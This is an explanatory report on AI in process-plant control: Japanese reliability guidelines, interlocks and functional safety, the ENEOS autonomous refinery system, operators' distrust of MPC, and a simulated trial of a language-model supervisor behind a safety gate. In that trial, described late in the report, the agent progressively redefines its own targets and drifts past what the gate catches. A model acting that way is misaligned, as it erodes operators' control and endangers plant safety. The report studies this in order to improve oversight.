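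Next, the company sets a level for each external quality. Risk avoidance, which concerns harm from the model's mistakes, can be set at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. Performance, which concerns productivity and efficiency, can be set at 0, 1 or 2. Higher levels require stricter internal quality, which runs from level 1 to level 3. For instance, a risk-avoidance level of 0.2 or a performance level of 2 requires internal level 2, and a risk-avoidance level of 1 requires internal level 3.

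These levels determine how thoroughly the developers must work, but they don't set a minimum accuracy. The plant owner and the supplier agree on any numerical targets, and developers can satisfy an internal requirement by explaining why it doesn't apply. Two models at the same level could therefore differ greatly in accuracy, whereas every emissions model that passes the EPA's test has met the same published limits.

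### How harm and human involvement set the risk level

A company sets the level of risk avoidance based on how much harm a wrong output could cause and how far a person could prevent that harm. The table shows a slightly simplified version of the council's rules. "Full assessment" means the simple method is not enough, so the company has to either assess the whole safety system or change the design.

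| Worst harm from a wrong output | Output goes straight to the plant | Model decides, person confirms | Model only informs a person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of at least ¥100 million | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Other injuries that need treatment, or damage of at least ¥10 million | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
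| Scratches, or damage below ¥10 million | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and negligible damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the people at risk of a scratch could easily avoid it, the level for a model that acts directly falls to 0.2. Otherwise, any closed-loop model needs a full assessment unless its mistakes would do negligible harm. The rules also treat every mistake as highly probable, which is a cautious choice for a quick method.

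The rules are less cautious about relying on people. The columns depend on who makes the decision and don't account for how much time that person has or how often people catch such mistakes. Staff at the European drug company that used AI to rate production incidents approved every rating and missed a consistent error, yet their approval would have counted as a safeguard under the council's rules. A plant could better justify using the lower levels if it had tested its operators with deliberately wrong outputs.

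A company can also lower the level by adding what the council calls an external safety mechanism, a rule-based check on the model's output. On the methanol column, such a check might reject any steam setting above a fixed maximum. The mechanism lowers the level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, but doesn't remove the need for a full assessment where the table requires one.

An interlock can have a larger effect because it limits the harm itself. Suppose a wrong steam setting could burst the column and kill someone, which would put it in the top row. If an independent interlock reliably cuts the steam well before the pressure becomes dangerous, the worst remaining result might be a little wasted product. The level would then be 0, even if nobody checked the model's settings.

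### What interlocks can and cannot do

The full assessment uses functional safety standards, mainly IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries. Under these standards, each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that rarely has to act, the SIL 1 target is a 1% to 10% chance of failure when the plant needs it, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

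The council doesn't allow a learned model to perform a safety function at SIL 2 or higher. If the assessment assigns a model such a function, the company has to redesign the system. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 likewise recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A model that meets the council's risk level 1 would also have to conform to IEC 61508 to qualify for SIL 1.

Testing alone would rarely justify more. To be 95 percent confident that a function fails in fewer than one in ten emergencies, engineers would need to see it handle 29 independent emergencies without a failure. For fewer than one in 100, they would need 299. A well-run plant doesn't have that many, and simulated ones may leave out whatever would confuse the model. For software, the standards therefore specify development methods instead of a failure rate. Many of those methods assume that someone wrote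 the program's rules and can review them, which isn't true of a learned model.

An interlock is easier to assess because it may simply compare one pressure with one limit. It also has to be independent of the model, because if both use the same pressure gauge, a fault in that gauge could cause errors in both.

A good interlock doesn't make the model's quality irrelevant, however. For an accident that happens only when the interlock fails,

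$$\text{accidents per year}=\text{demands per year}\times\text{probability that the interlock fails}$$

where a demand is an occasion on which the interlock has to act. Suppose the interlock fails once in 50 demands. If operators running the column by hand cause one demand every ten years, an accident would happen about once in 500 years. If a learned controller causes one demand a year, the figure is once in 50 years. The controller has made an accident ten times as likely, although nobody has changed the interlock. A controller that keeps the column steadier than operators do would have the opposite effect.

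ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report on functional safety, also covers such indirect effects. It classifies AI by its role, from AI that performs a safety function in the running system to AI so well separated that it can't affect one. AI that performs no safety function but can affect one indirectly falls in between. A controller that changes how often an interlock has to act would probably belong in this middle group.

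The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess the first under existing standards. The second needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can only offer guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and can set requirements.

### A model that sends its settings to the plant

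The Kawasaki system predicts what the process will do and chooses settings to keep it on target. The companies trained it on past operating data and simulator data, from which it learned how sensor values and valve movements are related (ENEOS, 2021). The council describes it as supervised regression, meaning developers fitted the model to examples with known outcomes. This is closer to how MPC uses a model than to the reinforcement learning used at Yokkaichi. The companies don't specify whether the model is a neural network.

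A chart in Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant Using AI* (2021) shows a case where the model predicted that a measure of product quality would exceed its upper limit if nobody intervened, and the system made an adjustment that kept the measure in range.

A model trained on plant records can learn some gains with the wrong sign, because the records contain operators' corrections. Simulated data can help prevent this if the simulator is accurate. Neither the council's summary nor the companies' announcements mention a separate check on the gains, so that would be one of a prospective buyer's first questions.

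In the council's standard example of a system that optimises plant operation, an operator decides whether to use each proposed setting. ENEOS and Preferred Networks instead planned to send the output directly to the plant, which puts their system in the strictest column of the table. Interlocks and safety valves would remain in place, and people would still monitor the unit. The council's summary doesn't give the risk level the companies chose, but according to the guidelines, the companies set the highest performance level, 2, for keeping production and energy efficiency above a certain value. Most of the internal qualities therefore had to meet at least level 2, whatever the risk level.

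The companies set two safety requirements. The first was that the system must not operate equipment beyond its design limits, so they restricted its output to a safe range. Engineers can easily check this by comparing every setting with a fixed minimum and maximum before it reaches a valve. But a setting within that range can still be harmful in some situations. For example, opening a valve to 60 percent might be fine at a high feed rate but far too much at a low one.

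The second requirement was that the system indicate whether current conditions are within its training range. If they are not, it should report "this is an unknown field".

### When unfamiliar conditions look familiar

Such a warning can go off when conditions are familiar. An operator then has to check a unit that the model could have handled, and may eventually start ignoring the warnings. The warning can also fail to go off when conditions are unfamiliar, in which case the model keeps moving valves based on untested predictions and operators have no reason to watch more closely. ENEOS and Preferred Networks treated missed warnings as the dangerous error and aimed to keep their rate below a certain level, which the council's summary doesn't give.

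That rate depends heavily on how a company calculates it. Suppose conditions are unfamiliar for 20 of every 1,000 hours. The system recognises 18 of those hours and also gives a false warning in 20 of the 980 familiar ones. It then reports familiar conditions for 962 hours and is wrong in two of them, or 0.2 percent. But it has missed two of the 20 unfamiliar hours, or 10 percent. The 10 percent figure is the one that matters for safety, because even a system that never gave a warning would be wrong in only 2 percent of its reports.

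The companies haven't described how their warning works. The simplest method would be to record each sensor's highest and lowest values during training and warn operators when any sensor leaves its range. This could produce too many false warnings, because the crude oil unit has 930 sensors. If each were outside its range 0.1 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be outside about 61 percent of the time. Real sensors often move together, so the actual figure would be lower, but it could still be too high for operators to take the warnings seriously.

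Separate ranges also miss unusual combinations. An alternative, similar to the monitor that Japanese engineers added to their ethylene soft sensor, is to measure how far the readings are from their usual pattern. For two readings, the squared distance is

$$d^2=\frac{x^2-2\rho xy+y^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the readings' distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Suppose feed and steam normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, $d^2$ is 2.3. If the feed is 1.5 above and the steam 1.5 below, $d^2$ is 90. Each reading is equally far from its average in both cases, but the second combination hardly ever occurs. If the readings follow a bell curve, a threshold of 9.2 for $d^2$ would give false warnings 1 percent of the time and easily detect the second combination.

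Like that monitor, this method can't detect a change that leaves the readings in their usual pattern. It also doesn't show whether the model is accurate inside the training range. The model may have learned the wrong response to certain conditions even if the records contain hundreds of hours of them.

A warning also has to lead to a suitable action. The council's summary doesn't explain whether the Kawasaki system then stops, keeps its last settings or continues until an operator takes over. Relying on operators to take over could become less reliable over time. ENEOS wanted the system partly because it expected to have fewer experienced operators, and those who remain will get less practice at running the unit by hand. They would also have to take over in the conditions that are hardest to manage. If ENEOS uses operators as the fallback, it will need to keep training them for those conditions.

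### From two days to continuous operation

The first trial was on a unit that extracts butadiene, which the Yokkaichi column also purifies. In December 2021, the companies announced that the system had run the unit for two days in a row and kept it stable through disturbances such as changes in the amount of feed. This shows that the system can run the unit, but two days is far too short to show how often it would fail.

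After more tests, continuous operation began in January 2023. Preferred Networks (2023) announced this about seven months later, when the companies already had some experience of routine use.

In January 2024, the system also began running an atmospheric distillation unit, which separates crude oil into products such as gasoline, kerosene and heavy oil. The table shows the companies' published figures for each stage.

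| Stage | Key factors monitored | Valves or other elements adjusted | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene unit, two-day trial | 25 | 12 | not given |
| Butadiene unit, later tests | 13 | 9 | not given |
| Butadiene unit, continuous operation | not given | 13 | 363 |
| Crude oil unit, continuous operation | 24 | 13 | 930 |

The later butadiene tests involved fewer factors and valves than the first trial, and the companies don't explain why. The engineers may have narrowed the task to make the system more reliable, or they may have counted differently.

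The crude oil unit has a similar number of valves but is a more demanding test, because refineries regularly switch from one crude to another. The guidelines describe a separate project by the engineering company Chiyoda, in which an experienced operator spends half a day about every three days continuously adjusting more than ten settings to suit the new oil. A mistake can damage equipment. Conditions change for hours during a switch, so there are more opportunities for the unit to leave the training range than during steady running.

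Preferred Networks (2024) reports that the system stabilised the unit during switching and was more stable and efficient than manual operation. A chart of the system controlling the unit during a switch shows that it can handle one, but not how it performs across all the combinations of crude that the refinery uses.

The companies give no percentages for efficiency, product quality or energy use on either unit. They also don't report how often operators took over, how often the system warned of unknown conditions, or whether DCS alarms fell close to zero, as the companies had intended. For Yokkaichi, Yokogawa did publish a figure of 40 percent less steam, which outsiders can question even though its baseline is unclear. The Kawasaki announcements suggest that the system works well enough for ENEOS to keep using it, but they give little evidence of how much it improves the units.

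Independent evidence is scarce. Bailey's *ENEOS and PFN begin world's first AI-based autonomous operation of crude-oil processing* repeats the companies' announcement for trade readers. The "world's first" description comes from a consulting firm, Globe-ing. ENEOS's undated page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* states that both units use the system in regular operation but gives no performance figures.

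ENEOS and Preferred Networks plan to install the system at other ENEOS refineries and then sell it to other companies. Under the guidelines, each plant would need its own assessment. This is sensible because another refinery may process different crudes and have different interlocks, and engineers could learn little about either from the Kawasaki record. The council also wants companies to update such a model whenever they change the equipment or operating procedures.

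### Did the guidelines change any decisions?

The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* reports that use of the guidelines had grown since November 2020, but it gives no numbers, and only about four months had passed. The revision's seven practical examples show that companies were willing to fill in the forms, but not that any company gave AI more or less responsibility because of the result.

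Kawasaki is the most promising case because a plant owner there did put AI in control of important equipment. But ENEOS and Preferred Networks had worked on the system together since 2019, before the guidelines existed, and a government subsidy helped pay for it. The assessment may have helped managers approve closed-loop operation, or led the engineers to add the warning about unknown conditions. It is equally possible that the companies would have made the same choices without it, and that the butadiene unit trials persuaded ENEOS to go further. Minutes of the approval meetings, or an earlier design without the warning, would help settle the question.

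The guidelines have had a clearer influence on other guidance. *Development of basic concept of quality management of the use of AI/ML*, by 河合, 小野寺 and colleagues, bases a draft method for nuclear power plants on the guidelines, but changes how companies would set the level of risk avoidance. Six of the ten authors work at the Mitsubishi Research Institute, which also prepared material for the original guidelines, so their choice is weaker evidence of the value of the guidelines' method than adoption by an unconnected group would be.

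## AI advisers and language-model agents in the control room

At Yokkaichi and Kawasaki, operators are responsible for a controller whose moves they don't approve one by one. Operators of conventional MPC have been in that position for decades, and they often respond by switching the controller off. Suppliers now sell AI advisers that answer questions about such controllers, and researchers have begun letting language models set the controllers' targets.

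### Why operators switch MPC off

Dow engineer Brian Ashcraft says that if operators see a system do something they can't explain, they are "obligated to turn it off", because their job is to keep the plant safe and running. Chemical Processing quotes him in *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, a 2026 report from a conference held by the software company AspenTech.

The trouble is that a correct move can look like a fault. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015), in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, give an example from a paper machine. One steam supply mainly controls the paper's moisture partway through drying, and a second mainly controls its moisture at the end. Suppose the second supply reaches its limit while the final moisture is still 2 points too high. With simple feedback loops, the first moisture would stay on target and the second would stay 2 points off. But extra steam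 from the first supply dries the paper at both places. If it lowers both moistures by the same amount $x$, an MPC that gives them equal weight solves

$$\min_x\; x^2+(2-x)^2$$

The answer is $x=1$, which leaves each moisture 1 point from its target. An operator used to simple control loops sees the controller push a good measurement off target for no obvious reason.

Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC*, write that operators sometimes mistake such moves for a malfunction and switch to manual control, which costs money and adds to their work. Forbes and colleagues also describe the opposite reaction, in which operators hand all responsibility to the MPC and blame it for every problem.

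Operators often have good reasons for switching off a controller. Howard Boder, a control engineer with 39 years' experience, lists many of them in *Switching off*. The controller's model may be out of date, or the designers may have left out a limit that matters to the operators. Some operators missed the training because they were on leave. Operators also tend to switch off a whole controller when only one part of it is faulty, so a large controller is more likely to end up off than a small one.

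### How often the controller is off

*Best practices improve control system performance*, published in Oil & Gas Journal in the years after Qin and Badgwell's 2003 survey, cites a survey reported by Shell in which advanced process control ran 86 percent of the time, equivalent to being off for 51 days a year. It also cites a study of ethylene plants in which the figure was 77 percent, equivalent to 84 days off. The article estimates that 25 percent of MPC applications fail within months and another 40 percent within about three years, but it gives no source for this estimate and argues for buying monitoring software.

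Other companies report very different figures. In 2012, the Norwegian oil company Statoil aimed to keep its MPC running at least 99 percent of the time. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* reports that companies have activated or optimised under 10 percent of their installed controllers "in some cases". McKinsey sells advice on this problem, and its figure does not separate controllers that are off from those that are badly tuned.

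Running time can also overstate how much a controller does. Boder once investigated a refinery optimiser that had been off for a long time. Over the years, operators had narrowed the limits on nearly every flow, temperature and pressure until the controllers beneath the optimiser had almost no room to make adjustments. Those controllers could have had excellent running time while doing little more than holding fixed setpoints. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

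A few sites let operators change only essential limits or switch the controller off. Boder points out that this forces engineers to deal with the underlying problem, though it also stops good operators from using their judgement. An operator who switches the controller off at least leaves a clear record of distrust that engineers can investigate.

None of these figures distinguishes justified distrust from mistaken distrust. At a North American pulp and paper mill that McKinsey describes, most operators had little faith in the controllers and ran the mill by hand. Their distrust was justified, because a review found that several controllers had never been set up properly and some critical sensors had never been calibrated.

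### Predicting what the controller will do

Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, told Chemical Processing about two operators who faced equipment failures on the same type of unit. In one case, a belt broke on a fan that cooled the vapour from a column. The operator realised that the controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, so he adjusted its model to hold the feed steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator could explain a cut in the feed only by saying that the controller had done it.

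These are only two anecdotes, but they show a skill needed to supervise an automatic controller. The first operator had to understand both the column and how the controller would respond wrongly to the failure. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) describes the same requirement in a written refinery procedure. On a catalytic cracking unit, a feedback loop adds hot catalyst when the temperature falls. If a blower fails and the unit loses half its air, the temperature also falls, but adding catalyst then lowers it further. The procedure told operators to enter an abnormally low temperature target so that the loop would not add catalyst.

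Engineers have tried for years to make controllers easier to predict. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied how operators work with MPC and found that the usual displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not support that work well. They designed graphical displays for monitoring, understanding and adjusting the controller. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators where the MPC expects to take the process and which limits are stopping it from reaching a target. On the paper machine, a display that marked the second steam supply as "at its limit" would explain most of the odd move.

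*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* describes similar visual tools that Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues worked on with a refinery in Burnaby, Canada. Few people have measured the benefit. Ranjan and Kaisare wrote in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control* in 2020 that few studies had tried to quantify operators' difficulties with MPC, and they built a simulated plant to do so.

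### An adviser that runs the controller's simulation

AspenTech's adviser, AVA, lets operators and engineers ask questions about DMC3, the company's MPC product. Heiko Claussen, AspenTech's chief technologist for AI, told Chemical Processing that a language model alone couldn't reliably explain a controller, because its answers would sound plausible whether or not they were true. AVA therefore takes its answers from simulations.

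In AspenTech's demonstration, a user asks why a crude oil unit is running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. AVA copies the controller's current state and uses the controller's predictions to simulate changes. It tries one variable after another to get as near as it can to 25,000 barrels, then ranks the results by how close they come. The user can trace each suggestion back to the simulation behind it.

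This is a much better basis for an answer than a language model's guess, but the answer still depends on the accuracy of the controller's model. If that model has a gain with the wrong sign, the simulation will repeat the error, so engineers still need to check the gains separately.

Dow tried AVA on a couple of DMC3 controllers. Dow's experts asked the adviser about running controllers and felt they learned little beyond what the controller's web display and AspenTech's existing monitoring software already showed. An expert who can see that a column's pressure is at its limit already knows why the feed is low. Ashcraft said Dow had not released the adviser to operators or less experienced local support staff because it cost too much for the value it delivered at the time.

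Ashcraft expects newer staff to benefit most, since they may not know which of several hundred numbers to look at. Deloitte expects about 20 percent of the chemical industry's workforce to retire by 2030, so plants will have more new staff. Dow's trial is good evidence that AVA adds little for experts, but it didn't test the adviser on newer staff, who are most likely to need it. On its product page, *Leverage Industrial AI to Enable Operators and Engineers*, AspenTech promises better operator acceptance and more controller uptime but gives no figures for either.

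### Acting without a diagnosis

Ashcraft also worries that newer operators will carry out a recommendation without finding out why the unit needs it. A fouled heat exchanger, an instrument that is starting to plug and a change in the feed can all reduce production, and each calls for a different response.

Suppose the crude unit has fallen to 24,000 barrels a day because the column pressure is at its upper limit, and the adviser calculates that a slightly higher limit would restore 25,000. That prediction may be correct, but if a dirty condenser has raised the pressure, the higher limit only delays the problem while dirt keeps building up. If a plugging gauge is reading too high, the true pressure was below the limit. Once someone cleans the gauge, the new limit will let the true pressure rise higher than engineers intended.

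AVA's simulations help an operator predict what a change would do to the plant, but not diagnose what has changed since last week. An operator could get a correct prediction and never look for the earlier change. The formaldehyde experiment suggests that this is a realistic worry, since the students with an AI adviser reacted faster but seemed to understand the plant less well.

A display could help by listing possible causes beside each recommendation, with a way to check each one, such as comparing the gauge with a second one. To find out whether AVA helps newer operators, Dow could give them simulated faults in which the top-ranked change is wrong for the actual cause, and count how often they investigate before making the change.

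### A language model that sets the targets

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested a language model with more authority. The model supervised a simulated 40-stage distillation column that separates two substances. The operators' targets were 99 percent of the lighter substance in the top product and 1 percent in the bottom product.

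Every five minutes, a program sends the language model the product compositions, the column's flow settings, the feed conditions and the accumulated error. The model returns a target for each of the two products and a short reason. A program with fixed rules rejects impossible answers, such as a top product less pure than the bottom one, and allows up to two revisions. The accepted targets go to an ordinary linear MPC, which adjusts the flows, so the language model never moves a valve directly.

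In some runs, the targets also have to pass a safety gate. The gate copies the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and checks nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and valve settings. If the copy breaks any limit, the gate blocks the proposal and reuses the last targets it accepted. The gate has no learned components, so an engineer can reproduce every decision.

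Rosenthal compared the language model, with and without the gate, against PID loops and a linear MPC that held the operators' targets. The main model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has openly available weights. The score was the integral of absolute error,

$$\mathrm{IAE}=\int |e(t)|\,dt$$

where $e$ is the products' distance from the operators' targets, so lower is better. The table shows the scores under normal operating conditions after four disturbances. Figures for the agent are medians of ten runs.

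| Disturbance | PID alone | MPC alone | Agent + MPC | Agent + gate + MPC | Agent + PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more feed | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | similar to no gate | 1.020 |
| 20% less feed | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.061 | 0.549 |
| Richer feed | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Leaner feed | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.147 |

### Where the agent added nothing

The agent did worse than MPC alone in three of the four cases when placed above MPC, and worse than the PID loops alone in all four when placed above the loops. The agent and MPC together did better than MPC alone only when the feed became richer. The agent can't have caused that improvement, because it repeated the operators' targets every time in those runs. The MPC underneath it must have had different settings from the MPC used for comparison.

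The runs with the gate give a fairer comparison because, in the last three rows, the gate blocked every proposal after the first and kept the operators' targets. Its column therefore shows how the same MPC performs when nobody changes its targets. Compared with those runs, the agent roughly tripled the error when the feed fell and nearly doubled it when the feed became leaner.

Across 16 less common operating conditions, the agent's error after disturbances was about ten times that of MPC. Rosenthal concludes that language models shouldn't be used for this kind of steady regulation. That seems right, and a stronger model might not do much better, because a supervisor should usually leave the targets alone there.

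The agent did better when the column started far from its targets under those unusual conditions. Its 95th-percentile error was 58.6, compared with 162.1 for MPC. Linear MPC is weak here because its model no longer fits the column well, which leaves more for a supervisor to improve.

This is the best evidence for the agent, but about 416 of its 800 runs on this task failed, and if the score leaves them out, it overstates the agent's performance. Rosenthal also didn't include a nonlinear MPC, or one that switches between models for different conditions. Both are established remedies for the same weakness, and Dow's nonlinear controller has run a real plant.

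A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, also did worse than MPC on disturbances, though only by a factor of about two. It completed just 33 of 800 runs on the task where DeepSeek did well.

### What the gate caught and what it missed

In one condition with a high feed rate, the agent failed badly in six of ten runs. After the feed rose by a further 20 percent, the bottom product drifted from its target, and the agent began to treat the drifted value as the new target. The MPC then moved the column to that value, the product drifted again, and the agent changed the target again. In one example without the gate, the lighter substance reached 69 percent of the bottom product instead of 1 percent.

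The gate didn't detect the start of this drift because each small change looked safe for the next 30 minutes. It intervened only when the forecast passed the 3 percent limit. By then the last accepted target had drifted too, so the gate held the column near the limit instead of bringing it back. The median error fell from 6.40 to 0.49.

Adding one instruction to the language model's prompt, clarifying that the operators' targets were fixed, worked better. The original wording, to minimise error, left this unclear. With the new prompt, none of ten runs drifted, and the median error was 0.13. However, engineers discovered the ambiguity only by watching the agent fail, so it would be unwise to rely on wording alone, and they still need the gate to guard against ambiguities they haven't found.

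The gate also caused problems that would soon lead operators to switch it off. Its upper limit for the top product was 99 percent, the same as the operators' target, so an overshoot of a few thousandths of a percentage point counted as a violation. This limit accounted for 534 of the gate's 590 interventions. In one condition, the gate rejected the operators' own targets at the start of all 50 runs and, with no earlier targets to fall back on, stopped each run.

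Rosenthal suggests setting the targets slightly inside the limits. That would remove most of the needless blocks, but probably some useful ones as well. In 318 cases the gate replaced a poor proposal with the operators' targets, and at least 262 of those replacements depended on the same badly placed limit. With more room between the targets and the limits, the gate would let through more proposals that are safe but worse than doing nothing.

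The gate's forecasts would also be less accurate in a real plant. In the experiment, they came from an exact copy of the simulation that stood in for the plant. A real plant's simulator always has errors, and at Darmstadt a controller developed with a carefully calibrated simulator still did worse on the real equipment.

### Products ahead of published trials

Rosenthal leaves tests on a real plant to future work, and there seem to be no published plant trials of a language model that sets control targets. Rosenthal also describes related work in which separate agents handle individual control loops and fixed priority rules settle conflicts between them, but the demonstration covered a single ventilation case.

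Suppliers have moved faster with products that keep agents further from the process. In November 2026, Siemens announced an agent that explains and checks control logic for engineers and builds new control modules. ControlRooms launched agents in September that detect production problems and help staff troubleshoot them. Cassels (2026) reports in *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* that Emerson is adding agent features from AVA to its process software.

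Honeywell's Experion Cognition sounds more ambitious. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) names the petrochemicals company Borouge International as the customer. It isn't clear whether a language model has any part in the control. Whether the operator can explain what the system is doing, as Ashcraft asks, would be a good question to ask about any of these products.

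### Official guidance and the operator's time

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), non-binding guidance for owners of critical infrastructure. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment.) The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to make sure the plant can return to conventional automation or manual control.

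Rosenthal's design meets the last recommendation easily. If the language model fails, the MPC can hold the operators' targets, so nobody has to run the column by hand. Interlocks could remain separate, as they do at Kawasaki. Keeping a human in the loop is harder. The operator would get a proposal every five minutes, or 96 in an eight-hour shift. Checking each for one minute would take a fifth of the operator's time, and a minute isn't enough to work out what a coupled column will do over the next half hour.

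Approving proposals one at a time would also be a poor way to prevent the drift, since each step looked reasonable. An operator would do better with a display that compares the current targets with the original ones and an alarm that sounds when they differ by more than a set amount.

Rosenthal proposes keeping MPC in control and using the agent only when the column has to move to a new operating condition. Nobody has tested this arrangement, but it would fit human review much better. An operator might get a few proposals in a day instead of 96 in a shift, and have time to discuss each one with an engineer.

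With AVA, the operator still makes the decision but has to find the cause first. The adviser responds in seconds, but checking a gauge or a condenser may require someone to walk out to the equipment. Operators usually have time for that when a unit is running slightly below target, but much less during an upset. With MPC alone, the operator has to notice a bad move, decide whether it is a fault and take over. CISA warns that when AI acts directly on a process, problems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA also says it is an open question whether current explanation methods are good enough for industrial control.

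### Keeping the skill to take over

Krebsbach and Musliner observed operators at more than five refineries and found that advanced control was either fully on or fully off, and that operators typically turned it off in abnormal situations. They then had to take over at a bad time, because the controller had been running the plant close to several limits at once to maximise profit.

Strobhar says operators grew rusty as advanced control took over their processes, and one operator told him advanced control "makes good operators better and bad operators worse". A contributor to Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* adds that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move a valve or setpoint when the MPC is off.

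Better controllers make this problem worse because they leave operators less practice at running the plant manually. A controller that runs 77 percent of the time leaves about 2,000 hours of manual operation a year, or 400 hours for each of five shift crews. At Statoil's goal of 99 percent, each crew would get less than 18 hours, many of them during upsets.

Kluge, Nazir and Manca (2014), in *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, argue that operators can learn to handle these systems, but that much of their training depends on which situations they happen to meet on the job. They recommend that operators practise handling many unexpected faults and learn how MPC reaches its decisions. CISA's guidance also recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses.

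The Control Global contributor says a detailed simulator is the best way to practise, but is too expensive for most users and hard to maintain. A plant without one could schedule some manual running in stable conditions, which would preserve the operators' feel for the valves but not their ability to recognise a broken fan belt.
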